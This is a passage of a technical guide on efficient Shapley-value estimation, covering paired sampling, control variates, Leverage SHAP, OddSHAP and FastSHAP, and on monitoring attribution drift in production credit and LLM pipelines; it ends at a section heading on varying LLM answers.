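Some estimates need far fewer model evaluations than others to reach the same accuracy. A company can choose its coalitions more carefully, correct the result with a known answer, or pick background rows that represent the data better. It can also train a second model to output the scores directly. Researchers usually measure the computation in coalitions rather than model evaluations.

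### Pairing each coalition with its complement

In paired sampling, a program that draws a coalition also evaluates its complement, the coalition of all the other features. If it draws savings alone in the loan example, it also evaluates payment history and loan size together. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) added this step to KernelSHAP and tested it on 100 cases from each of four datasets. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed nine times as many coalitions on average to reach the same error. It needed about 14 times as many on German credit data and 2.5 times as many on breast cancer data.

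Rearranging the Shapley formula shows why this works. With P for payment history, S for savings and L for loan size, the score for savings is

$$\tfrac13[v(PSL)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac13[v(S)-v(PL)]+\tfrac16[v(PS)-v(L)]+\tfrac16[v(SL)-v(P)]$$

which comes to 0.200 − 0.047 + 0.025 + 0.042 = 0.220. Each bracket subtracts a complement from its coalition, so the score depends only on differences within pairs. If the average predicted risk were 0.10 higher for both members of a pair, no score would change. A program that draws only one member picks up the pair's overall level as noise, and drawing both cancels it. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved that this holds for any model and any number of features.

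Sampling an order together with its reverse has the same effect, because the two orders pass through complementary coalitions. In single orders, the contribution of savings minus that of loan size ranges from −0.20 to 0.20. The averages for the three pairs of opposite orders are −0.025, 0.035 and 0.005, much closer to the exact gap of 0.005. The program needs about 96 pairs, or 192 orders, instead of 4,000 orders for that gap to be two standard errors wide.

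Pairing doesn't always help. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives the exact condition under which it does for an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP. Pairing reduces this variant's error whenever the model's outputs all have the same sign, as predicted probabilities do. Log odds can be positive or negative, and pairing can then make the estimate worse. For the ordinary regression version, Fumagalli and colleagues found that pairing helped on every dataset they tested, but they caution that this isn't guaranteed in general.

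Many companies already benefit from pairing. Musco and Witter (2024) say in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that the SHAP library's KernelSHAP uses it, and *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) describes it as the default in the R package shapr.

### Deciding when to stop

Covert and Lee also gave KernelSHAP a stopping rule. The program estimates the standard deviation of each score as it runs, and stops when the largest one falls below a chosen share of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, such as 1%. Because the error follows the square-root rule, the program can also forecast the total number of coalitions it needs:

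$$N=n\left(\frac{\text{largest standard deviation after } n \text{ coalitions}}{t\times(\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score})}\right)^2$$

where $t$ is the chosen share. Suppose a larger model gives the same top and bottom scores as the loan example, 0.220 and 0.165, and the largest standard deviation after 1,000 coalitions is 0.0055. That is 10% of the gap, so a 1% target needs 100 times as many coalitions, or 100,000.

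With a 10% target the program would stop at once, even though the standard deviation of 0.0055 is larger than the 0.005 gap between savings and loan size. A lender that cares about the order of its reasons should set the target by the gaps between neighbouring features in the ranking. The rule also measures only the error from drawing coalitions, not any error from the background rows.

For ordinary KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee estimate the standard deviation from several small batches of coalitions. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, couldn't get this to work reliably, and it occasionally gave wildly wrong values. They got better results by resampling the coalitions already drawn.

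### Correcting an estimate with a known answer

A control variate is a second quantity that the program estimates from the same random draws, and whose exact value is already known. Suppose a simple formula approximates the lender's model, and the formula's exact score for savings is 0.200. The sampled coalitions give estimates of 0.230 for the formula and 0.250 for the model. The formula's estimate is 0.030 too high, so the model's is probably too high by a similar amount, and subtracting 0.030 gives a corrected estimate of 0.220.

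In general, the corrected estimate is

$$\tilde A=\hat A-c\,(\hat B-B)$$

where $\hat A$ is the model's estimated score, $\hat B$ is the formula's estimated score and $B$ is the formula's exact score. If $r$ is the correlation between the two estimates, the best choice of $c$ leaves a share $1-r^2$ of the original variance. With $r=0.9$, 19% of the variance remains, so the program needs about a fifth as many coalitions for the same accuracy. With $r=0.5$, it still needs three-quarters of them.

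Goldwasser and Hooker's method, ControlSHAP, approximates the model with a Taylor expansion, a formula built from the model's slopes and curvature at the applicant's values. This formula's exact Shapley values are easy to compute. The table shows how much ControlSHAP reduced the variance of KernelSHAP's scores when absent features took their values from background data.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
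| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 94% | 80% | 14% |
| Breast cancer | 87% | 86% | 14% |
| Bank marketing | 84% | 25% | 4% |
| Census income | 3% | −1% | 7% |

The weak results for random forests matter little, because TreeSHAP can explain those models exactly. For neural networks, which TreeSHAP can't explain, the reduction ranged from most of the variance to none. A company can predict the reduction with little extra computation, because the program can estimate $r$ from its own draws. Goldwasser and Hooker found that these predictions closely matched the reductions they measured.

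Li and colleagues use a simpler control variate. They subtract the average output over the coalitions drawn so far, which reduces the noise without changing any Shapley value. Adding this step to ordinary pairing has no benefit, because pairing already cancels any constant.

### Drawing every coalition size equally often

KernelSHAP favours coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 16 features, if it draws purely at random, about 32% of its coalitions have exactly one feature present or one absent. Musco and Witter replaced these probabilities with leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the fit. They proved that leverage scores make every coalition size equally likely for this regression. Their method picks a size from 1 to 15 at random and then a random coalition of that size, so sizes 1 and 15 together get only 13% of the draws.

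Their method, Leverage SHAP, also uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. On eight datasets, its squared error was on average about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP, which means the typical error was about 30% smaller. Doubling the number of coalitions would achieve roughly the same reduction. Pairing helped more than the new probabilities did, cutting the squared error by a factor of about four or more in their main tests.

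For $n$ features, the method guarantees a regression nearly as good as one on all coalitions if it samples a number of coalitions proportional to $n\log n$, plus a term that grows with the required precision. The error in the scores also depends on how well a sum of separate feature effects can describe the model. A model with strong interactions needs more coalitions, and a company doesn't know in advance how strong those interactions are.

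Such guarantees cover the worst case, so they are poor guides to how many coalitions to sample. Li and colleagues prove a bound with explicit constants for a related method. For a model with 20 features and outputs within 0.5 of zero, their formula requires about 180,000 coalitions to keep the Euclidean error of the scores below 0.05 with 95% probability. Exact computation takes about a million, and the SHAP library uses 2,088 by default.

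Several successors appeared in 2026. Fumagalli and colleagues introduced OddSHAP, which fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions to find groups of features that interact strongly, then adds those interactions to the regression, except those that pairing cancels. With 10,000 coalitions, its squared error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the datasets they report. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) applies leverage scores to another family of estimators.

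OddSHAP's advantage is smaller on neural networks, where companies need it most, than on tree models. At about 100 coalitions per feature, its squared error was 4 to 16 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on five tree models with 30 or more features, but only 1.7 and 2.7 times lower on two neural networks. Researchers often test these estimators on tree models because TreeSHAP gives the correct answers, and a method that uses trees to find interactions probably has an advantage there. OddSHAP also needs at least ten coalitions per feature to model any interactions, and its own computing time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions.

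### Choosing fewer, better background rows

In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) reduce the other half of the computation with a method called "compress then explain". It uses an algorithm called kernel thinning to pick a small set of real rows that together resemble the full data. The algorithm minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two sets' average values for any function in a broad class of smooth functions. Under some technical assumptions, the error in any coalition's average prediction is at most this discrepancy times the model's largest possible output.

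Compression reduced KernelSHAP's average error by about 39% on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, compared with using the same number of random rows. By the square-root rule, random sampling would need 2.7 times as many rows to match that accuracy, and Baniecki and colleagues measured twofold to threefold savings across their experiments. Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second, while explaining 9,000 cases with 128 rows took half an hour.

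A lower average error doesn't guarantee a steadier ranking. In Hwang and colleagues' reruns, compression helped on Give Me Some Credit but not on the two small datasets. Baniecki and colleagues left small datasets out of their tests and warn that categorical features can cause problems. German Credit is small and has many categories, which may explain the difference.

### Training a model to produce the scores

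A learned explainer is a second model, usually a neural network, that takes a case and outputs its attribution scores directly. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, showed how to train one without computing any Shapley values first. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\emptyset)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

over random cases $x$ and random coalitions $S$, drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. Suppose the network gives our loan applicant 0.15 for payment history, 0.24 for savings and 0.18 for loan size. These add up to 0.57 instead of 0.60, so the program adds 0.01 to each. If it then draws savings and loan size as the coalition, their scores sum to 0.44, while the average predicted risk actually rises by 0.35. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the squared difference and moves on to another case.

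The exact scores would not match this coalition's value either, since 0.220 and 0.215 sum to 0.435. When features interact, no list of separate scores can match the value of every coalition, so even a perfect explainer has a training error above zero. A company therefore can't judge an explainer's accuracy from its training error and has to compare the explainer's output with reference scores.

Jethani and colleagues did this on several tabular datasets. On news, census and bankruptcy data, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 coalitions per case to match FastSHAP's single pass. FastSHAP therefore needed far less computation per case, but it was only about as accurate as KernelSHAP run near KernelSHAP's default budget.

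A learned explainer has to be trained before it can explain anything. Suppose a lender trains one on 36,000 past cases, draws 32 coalitions for each, uses 100 background rows and goes through the data 100 times. Training then takes 11.5 billion model evaluations, as many as explaining 112,500 applicants by sampling at 102,400 evaluations each. A lender making a million decisions a day would make up for that computation within hours, but one making 100 a day would need about three years.

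By default, FastSHAP reduces training computation by replacing the background rows with another trained model, which predicts from incomplete inputs in one evaluation. That model approximates an average over similar cases, so the scores measure something different from KernelSHAP's. FastSHAP can also train with background rows, but this takes more computation.

Explainers can also be trained on rough scores. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) used noisy estimates that needed little compute, and often got results ten times faster than existing approaches. If each training label for savings comes from a single random order, similar applicants get labels such as 0.15, 0.30 and 0.16, and the network learns something close to their average. Covert and colleagues show that random noise only slows the training. But if the labels are wrong on average, the network learns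 the wrong scores. For example, an explainer trained on scores from a K-means background would reproduce that background's errors.

Later work has applied learned explainers where sampling is too slow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses them because a single pass fits within the millisecond limits of production risk systems. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies them to neural operators, which are networks whose inputs are whole functions. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses a FastSHAP-style explainer on models that combine images and text, for which accurate sampling can take thousands of passes per case.

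### Do learned explainers solve reproducibility?

A trained explainer makes no random draws, so it returns the same scores for the same input, apart from rounding. It therefore passes a rerun test for the same reason as a sampling method with a fixed seed, and passing is equally weak evidence that the scores are right.

The errors of a learned explainer are systematic. If it gives an applicant 0.21 for savings and 0.23 for loan size, when the exact scores are 0.220 and 0.215, every rerun wrongly ranks loan size above savings. Similar applicants probably get similar errors, so averaging over many cases doesn't remove them, whereas independent sampling errors would mostly cancel out. If the explainer overstates the savings score by 0.01 for people with short credit histories, and their share of applicants rises from 20% to 40%, the average savings score rises by 0.002 even if the exact average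 hasn't changed.

Errors are also likely to grow when applicants stop resembling the training data, which is when a drift monitor matters most. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learned explainer can recover exact Shapley values, but only if training finds the best possible solution, the network is flexible enough, and the input can occur in the training data.

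The random draws still affect the result, but they now happen during training. The network usually starts from random weights and learns from random cases and coalitions, so a different training seed produces a different explainer. To measure this variation, a lender has to train several explainers and compare their scores for the same applicants, which multiplies the one-time training computation.

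An explainer also goes out of date when the company updates the monitored model, and the usual check on the total may not reveal the problem. Suppose the new model relies less on savings, so it predicts a risk for the loan applicant that is 0.54 above the reference level instead of 0.60. The old explainer still outputs 0.15, 0.24 and 0.18, and the program subtracts 0.01 from each so that they sum to 0.54. The total is now correct, but the scores still reflect the old model. Logging the size of the correction would help, although the correction stays small if the new model weighs the features differently but predicts the same risk. A better check is to explain a sample of cases with KernelSHAP at a high budget and compare the scores. At 9.6 seconds per case, 100 cases take 16 minutes.

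### Comparing the methods

| Method | Evaluations needed | Run-to-run variation | Bias | Upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired sampling | 2.5 to 14 times fewer coalitions than unpaired KernelSHAP | Lower | Negligible in tests | None |
| Control variates | From about 6% of the usual coalitions to no saving | Lower if the approximation is good | No bias found in tests | New approximation for each model |
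| Leverage SHAP | About half the coalitions of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP | Lower | Shrinks with more coalitions | None |
| OddSHAP | At least ten coalitions per feature, preferably 100 or more | Much lower on tree models, somewhat lower on neural networks | Shrinks with more coalitions | None, but slow at large budgets |
| Compressed background | A half to a third of the rows | Usually lower, and none from the background if the company stores the rows | Small fixed difference from the full data | New rows when the reference data change |
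| Learned explainer | One pass per case, after costly training | None until retraining | Systematic and unknown without checks | Retraining and checking after every model update |

Savings on coalitions and on background rows multiply. If Leverage SHAP halves the coalitions and compression cuts the rows to between a half and a third, a company needs a quarter to a sixth of the model evaluations for about the same error. Neither method requires maintaining a second model, so both are sensible first steps for most companies.

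A learned explainer makes sense when a company needs scores within milliseconds or explains enough cases to save much more compute than the training uses. Frequent model updates weaken the case for one, because each update requires retraining the explainer and measuring its errors again. For credit denials, the lender could use the learned explainer for monitoring and estimate refused applicants' scores separately by sampling, with enough coalitions and background rows to keep the order of the main reasons stable.

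## Building explanations into a monitoring pipeline

A prediction pipeline is the chain of programs that receives an application, returns a prediction and stores a record of both. To add explanations, a company has to decide which predictions to explain, when to explain them and what to keep. These decisions are easy for many tree models because TreeSHAP is fast, but they matter much more to a lender whose explainer has to sample and takes 9.6 seconds per case.

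### From application to stored explanation

When someone applies for a loan, the lender's program converts the application into the columns the model expects, queries the model and returns a decision. In the background, it logs a case number, the time, the model version, the applicant's data and the predicted risk. It doesn't have to compute the explanation scores yet. If the log is complete, the lender can explain the decision a second later, that night or two years later.

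| When the lender explains the case | Which cases | Suitable method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | Decisions where a customer or loan officer sees the reasons on screen | TreeSHAP or a learned explainer |
| Overnight | All other refusals, plus a random sample for drift monitoring | KernelSHAP, with a larger budget for refusals |
| On request | Complaints and cases an auditor selects | KernelSHAP, run several times |

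Cloud services support a similar division. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, a customer's program can request predictions with or without attribution scores.

Suppose a lender processes a million applications a day and refuses a tenth of them. At 9.6 seconds each, explaining the refusals takes about 267 GPU-hours, or 11 GPUs running all day. Explaining every decision would take 111 GPUs. Most approved applicants never ask for an explanation, so the lender can explain approvals only on request.

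### How many cases a drift monitor needs

A drift monitor compares averages, so it can work with a small random sample. The table assumes that a feature's absolute score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across applicants.

| Cases explained | GPU-hours | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.0016 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 267 | 0.00016 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,667 | 0.00005 |

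Explaining a sample of 10,000 cases takes 1% of the computing needed to explain every case, and the sample is precise enough to detect a change of 0.002 in a feature's average score. Explaining every case would make the average more precise, but changes too small to detect in the sample would rarely matter to the lender.

Small groups need extra sampling. If 1% of applicants are under 21, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, and the standard error for that group is 0.005. The lender can explain predictions for another 900 applicants under 21 in about 2.4 GPU-hours, which reduces the error to 0.0016. When it calculates the average for all applicants, it has to give the group its true weight of 1%.

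The lender shouldn't use its explanations of refusals as the monitoring sample. If it starts refusing applicants with a predicted risk above 0.4 instead of 0.5, the refused group will include people with lower risks, and the group's average scores will probably change even though the model hasn't.

With a fixed number of explanations, more frequent checks leave fewer cases per check. Google Cloud runs its monitoring job every 24 hours by default and allows hourly checks. A lender that spreads 10,000 explanations over 24 hourly checks has about 417 cases per check, with a standard error of 0.0024. The lender would notice a sudden fault sooner but miss smaller changes.

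Monitoring fewer features can also save computation. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends this for models with many features, to reduce both computation and noise. It would save little with KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores from the same coalitions, but it would still reduce false alarms, because each extra feature is another chance for a random change to cross the alert level.

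### How Amazon's attribution monitor works

Amazon SageMaker Clarify is a commercial service that computes attribution scores and checks them for drift. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Model Explainability Monitor for Batch Transform* sets it up for a model that predicts which customers will leave.

First, a baseline job computes explanation scores for a reference dataset, usually the training data, and averages each feature's absolute scores. To avoid slowing the live model, the job queries a temporary copy and deletes it afterwards. The service then runs the same analysis on recent inputs every hour and compares the new averages with the baseline. Without a baseline, it can still compute scores but doesn't report violations.

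The example uses only 100 coalitions per case and a single background row of column averages, so a case takes roughly 100 model evaluations instead of the 102,400 in the timed job. But a model with ten features has 1,024 coalitions, so 100 can't cover them all. The example also limits each job to one hour, in which the timed job's processor would finish only 375 explanations at 9.6 seconds per case.

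AWS saves the scores of individual cases by default according to this page, but not according to its page on SHAP baselines, so a company that needs these scores should turn the setting on explicitly.

### The ranking score and its alert level

Clarify measures drift with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score that search engineers use to judge rankings. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula:

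$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature in place $i$ of the baseline ranking, $f'_i$ is the feature in place $i$ of the live ranking, and $a$ is a feature's baseline score. The first three places have weights of 1, 0.631 and 0.5. If the order hasn't changed, the score is 1. Clarify raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

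AWS gives the example of a hypothetical college admissions model with baseline scores of 0.70 for test results, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, the ranking of these features reverses, so the NDCG drops to 0.69 and triggers an alert.

The same reversal can go unnoticed if the baseline scores are closer together. Suppose the loan model's baseline averages are 0.220 for savings, 0.215 for loan size and 0.165 for payment history.

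| Live order | Weighted sum | NDCG | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings, loan size, payment history | 0.438 | 1.000 | No |
| Loan size, savings, payment history | 0.436 | 0.996 | No |
| Payment history, loan size, savings | 0.411 | 0.937 | No |

The full reversal gives the lowest possible score, so this monitor can never raise an alert, whatever happens to the model or the applicants. A lender should calculate the lowest possible score from its own baseline before relying on the 0.90 level. With two features, swapping them triggers an alert only if the smaller baseline score is less than about 62% of the larger.

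NDCG also depends only on the order of the live scores, not their size. If savings rose to 0.50 while loan size and payment history fell to 0.08 and 0.02, the model would depend almost entirely on savings, but the NDCG would still be 1.

The formula does have an advantage when the scores are noisy, because random errors mostly swap features with similar scores, which barely reduces the NDCG. The main problem is therefore the alert level. A lender could rerun the monitor on several samples from a period without known changes and set the alert level just below the lowest NDCG it gets.

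An alert doesn't identify which feature caused it. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains that the service evaluates all the features together, so the violation report has no field for a feature's name. But the job publishes each feature's average score, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*. Engineers can plot these averages or set a separate alarm for each feature, which would catch the change in savings that NDCG misses.

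### What the cloud providers offer now

Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* directs companies to the SHAP library, which Clarify uses, and to free sample pipelines they can adapt.

Amazon also closed Model Monitor, the service that schedules Clarify's drift checks. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says the replacement supports attribution drift detection, but doesn't list this as a focus of any of the seven sample pipelines. The four pipelines for predictive models track changes in the data and in prediction quality. A separate notebook calculates SHAP scores, so a company may have to write its own code to compare the scores and send alerts.

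The default alert levels in the samples also differ. One pipeline raises an alert when more than 30% of the input features drift, and another when more than 5% do. With ten features, the first raises an alert when at least four drift, and the second when at least one does.

Google Cloud also deprecated Vertex Explainable AI in March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. The newest version of its monitoring product, still in preview, tracks changes in SHAP values, but Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists Explainable AI among the services customers pay for when they use the product. Companies that rely on this feature need to find out what will compute these values after the shutdown.

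As of 2025, Microsoft also offered attribution drift monitoring as a preview. It used NDCG and compared live data with the training data. Microsoft did not include it in the default monitoring setup, which covered changes in the inputs, the predictions and the quality of the data.

### How estimator noise can look like drift

A company that builds its own monitor has to choose how to average the scores. The usual choice, the mean absolute score, has a weakness when the scores come from sampling. Suppose a feature has no effect on the model, so its true score is zero for everyone. KernelSHAP's estimates for it are sometimes slightly positive and sometimes slightly negative. Taking absolute values makes them all positive, so they no longer cancel out. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is

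$$\mathbb{E}\,|\varepsilon|=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

With a standard deviation of 0.02, the feature has a mean absolute score of about 0.016, even if the company explains a million cases.

Now suppose an engineer quadruples the number of coalitions, which halves the standard deviation to 0.01. The table shows the effect on features whose true score is the same for every applicant.

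| True score | Mean absolute score, standard deviation 0.02 | Mean absolute score, standard deviation 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The first feature seems to lose half its influence, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed. If the engineer cuts the budget instead, minor features seem more important. An alarm on each feature's score could go off in either case. NDCG is less sensitive to this problem because equal noise in every feature raises the small scores without changing their expected order.

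Clarify's monitor reuses the baseline job's settings by default, which reduces the risk of an accidental mismatch. A company with its own pipeline should recompute the baseline whenever it changes the budget, the background rows or the SHAP library. It can also run the old and new versions of the explainer on the same 1,000 cases, which takes about 5.3 GPU-hours if both run at the earlier speed. Any difference then comes from the explainer, since the cases and the model are the same.

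Averaging the scores with their signs would let the noise cancel, but real effects could cancel too. If savings raise the risk by 0.10 for half the applicants and lower it by 0.10 for the rest, the average is zero. It is better to explain each case twice with different random draws, multiply the two scores, and average the products. If the errors are independent and average zero, the noise cancels and the mean product is the mean squared true score. In this example, the mean product is 0.01, and its square root gives the correct size of 0.10. This doubles the computing per case, so the lender can explain only half as many applicants with the same total computing.

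### The Explanation Shift detector

Comparing averages can miss changes in how the scores vary between applicants. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) compare the whole distribution. They compute SHAP scores for held-out cases from the original data and for new cases, then train a second model, a simple classifier, to tell the old cases from the new using only the scores.

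The result is an AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random new case as more likely to be new than a random old case. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The classifier must be tested on cases it wasn't trained on, because it could have memorised its training cases. If it is linear, its coefficients also show which features' scores changed.

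Mougan and colleagues compared the detector with other measures in two experiments. In the first, they made artificial data in which two features gradually became correlated while each feature's distribution stayed the same. In the second, they trained models on US income data from one ethnic group and gradually added people from another. The table shows each measure's correlation with the size of the change, where 1 is perfect.

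| Measure | Two features become correlated | A new group appears (XGBoost model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation Shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Statistical test of each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Classifier trained on the inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| NDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The detector worked well in both experiments, but so did comparing the predictions, which requires no explanations. A correlation also shows only whether a measure rises steadily with the change, not how soon the measure would raise an alarm or how many false alarms it would cause.

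Explanations are most useful when changes in the inputs cancel out in the predictions. Suppose new applicants have less in savings but also want smaller loans, so their predicted risks stay the same. The SHAP scores for both features would still shift. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial example in which two features swapped ranges and the predictions kept the same distribution. Explanations can also prevent false alarms. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no connection with the outcome, the test on the inputs detected a change but the test on the SHAP scores didn't.

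Another experiment used a model trained on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. The 2018 data from California was the most similar to the training data, and Puerto Rico's was the least. The detector identified place of birth as the main reason for the difference in Puerto Rico, which gives an engineer a starting point for investigation.

The detector is also vulnerable to changes in sampling noise. If a feature's true score is always zero and the standard deviation of its estimates falls from 0.02 to 0.01, a classifier that uses the size of the scores can reach an AUC of 0.70 from that feature alone. For comparison, the AUC between California and Puerto Rico was 0.74 in a test with linear models. A linear detector wouldn't detect the change in noise because the average signed score is still zero, but it would also miss a real change that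 affected only the spread of the scores.

### When stable scores are misleading

A model can become less accurate even when its inputs, predictions and attribution scores stay the same. For example, if interest rates rise, applicants with the same savings and payment history may default more often than before, which would make the model's predictions too optimistic. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't find this kind of change without the true outcomes, and that it can't predict a loss of accuracy.

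*FMMO* found similar failures when the inputs did change. Its experiments added noise to test data and compared the most important features before and after. On one artificial dataset, a random forest's AUC for its own predictions fell from about 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features kept the same order. Conversely, on consumer spending data, a random forest's AUC fell by less than half a percentage point, but only one of its top three features kept its rank.

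Stable scores can also hide unequal harm. The paper's experiment on criminal-risk data altered age and race and measured how often a model wrongly labelled people as high risk. With the stronger change, this error rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other group. Age wasn't among the top five features before or after, so a monitor tracking only those features would have missed a change in age.

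The paper proposes combining several checks and raising an alert if any of them finds a problem. This framework raised an alert in all 22 tests, including some where performance barely changed. None of the tests used unchanged data, so they don't show how often the framework would raise a false alarm.

Attribution drift can sometimes warn of a failure before it happens. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested this on models that classify networks, such as groups of linked transactions. The models had a statistical guarantee that their set of likely answers would contain the right one 90% of the time, and the study measured how long before this guarantee failed the explanations raised an alarm. In simulations of 130 steps, the alarm came 8 to 14.5 steps early for four kinds of gradual change. For one of the four, the planned measure failed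 and the warning came from one they added afterwards.

They attribute the early warning to the model having two ways to reach the right answer. Suppose a lender's model can recognise risky applicants from either their savings or their payment history. If the savings data gradually become unreliable, the explanation scores shift towards payment history while the predictions are still correct. The predictions fail only when payment history becomes unreliable too. In the simulations, when part of the network gradually disappeared, models with a good fallback gave a median warning of 29 steps. Models without one typically gave no warning.

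When Szandala and Raczkowski increased the number of background connections in the network, the guarantee failed in all 30 runs, but the monitor's main measure never raised an alarm. A second measure of how importance was distributed detected the change. A lender should likewise monitor its inputs and predictions alongside the scores, and check accuracy as soon as it knows which borrowers repaid.

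### The record needed to repeat an explanation

When a monitor raises an alarm, an engineer may need to recompute old explanations to find the cause. The record used to recompute them also lets an auditor check a disputed decision.

| Item | What to keep |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | The model file itself, with a unique identifier |
| Input | The applicant's values at the time of the decision, including blanks |
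| Preprocessing | The code, category lists and any averages used to fill in missing values |
| Background rows | The rows themselves, or a link to a copy that nobody can change |
| Seeds | The seed for each random generator and each parallel process |
| Budget and settings | The number of coalitions, the limit on features and the output scale |
| Library versions | The exact version of every package, and the type of processor |
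| Stored scores | The original scores, the reference level and the prediction |

The lender needs to record exactly which rows made up the background, because a label such as "100 random training rows" could describe many different backgrounds. It also needs to save the applicant's data as it was at the time of the decision, because the savings balance in the current account record may have changed since then. Most of the other items need to be stored only once per model version, and each case's log entry can refer to them.

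Because a seed doesn't always control KernelSHAP's draws, a lender may also want to save the coalitions and the average prediction for each. For a model with 16 features and a budget of 1,024 coalitions, this takes about 6 kilobytes per case. An auditor can then repeat the regression and check the scores without querying the model. The auditor should still recompute a few of the stored predictions with the original model and background rows, since repeating the regression doesn't show that they are right.

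The scores take even less space. Ten scores at standard precision take 40 bytes, so a million explanations fit in 40 megabytes, while recomputing them would take 2,667 GPU-hours. Privacy is a bigger concern than storage, because the background rows may be other people's financial records. Before the lender promises to reproduce old explanations, it has to decide how long it can keep those rows.

AWS lists the files for existing Clarify customers to archive if they need an audit trail, including the scores for individual cases and the baseline files. These files preserve the results, but repeating the calculation also requires the model, the settings and the software.

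The lender can test its record by recomputing explanations for stored cases. Recomputing 50 every night would take about eight minutes at 9.6 seconds each. If the new scores differ from the old ones by more than rounding error, the engineer can look for the cause while the old model and software are still available, instead of discovering the problem during an audit.

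## Explaining large language models in production

Storing the model, the input and the seed is usually enough for a lender to repeat its explanation of a credit score, but it may not be enough to repeat a large language model's answer, let alone the explanation. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and write their answers one token at a time.

Suppose the lender uses a large language model to read an applicant's letter and decide whether a loan officer should review the case. The input has 1,000 tokens instead of ten columns. Each evaluation takes far more computation than one with a tree model, and the output is text that can change from one run to the next.

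An explainer still needs a number to explain, which can be the log probability that the model gives to the answer the lender recorded, such as "review". For a longer answer, the explainer adds up the log probabilities of the tokens, which takes only one pass through the model because the text is already known. Generating a new answer for every coalition would take longer and would require measuring how much two texts differ.

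### What it costs to explain a 1,000-token prompt

If the lender's server processes 10,000 tokens a second, one pass through the letter takes 0.1 seconds. The explainer replaces absent tokens with a neutral placeholder, so each coalition needs one pass.

For a 1,000-token letter, the simplest method removes one token at a time and needs 1,001 passes, including one for the full letter. But if the letter mentions a missed payment twice, removing either mention may change little, so both will seem unimportant. Shapley estimates avoid this by removing tokens in different combinations, called coalitions, which takes more passes. The SHAP library's default budget would be 4,048 coalitions, or about four per token. OddSHAP, one of the more efficient estimators, needs at least ten per token and preferably 100.

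| Unit scored | Number of units | Removing one at a time | Ten coalitions per unit | 100 coalitions per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | 1,000 | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Sentence of 25 tokens | 40 | 4 seconds | 40 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Passage of 100 tokens | 10 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |

Scoring sentences instead of tokens reduces computation by a factor of 25, whatever the server's speed. At 100 coalitions per unit, explaining 10,000 letters a day would take about 1,160 such servers if the units are tokens and 46 if they are sentences. With ten passages, 1,024 coalitions cover every combination, so the scores are exact after about 102 seconds.

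Removing whole sentences also leaves more natural text than removing individual tokens. Removing "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses its meaning, and removing random tokens produces text unlike the model's usual input. As with blocks of credit features, a sentence's score doesn't show which part mattered, but the lender can score the 40 sentences first and then the 25 tokens of the highest-scoring sentence, keeping the rest of the letter unchanged. At 100 coalitions per unit, this takes 6,500 passes, or about 11 minutes.

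Servers can also reduce computation by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. When the explainer removes one token, everything before it stays the same, so the server can avoid about half the processing on average. Random coalitions usually differ within the first few tokens, so reusing stored results saves almost no computation.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

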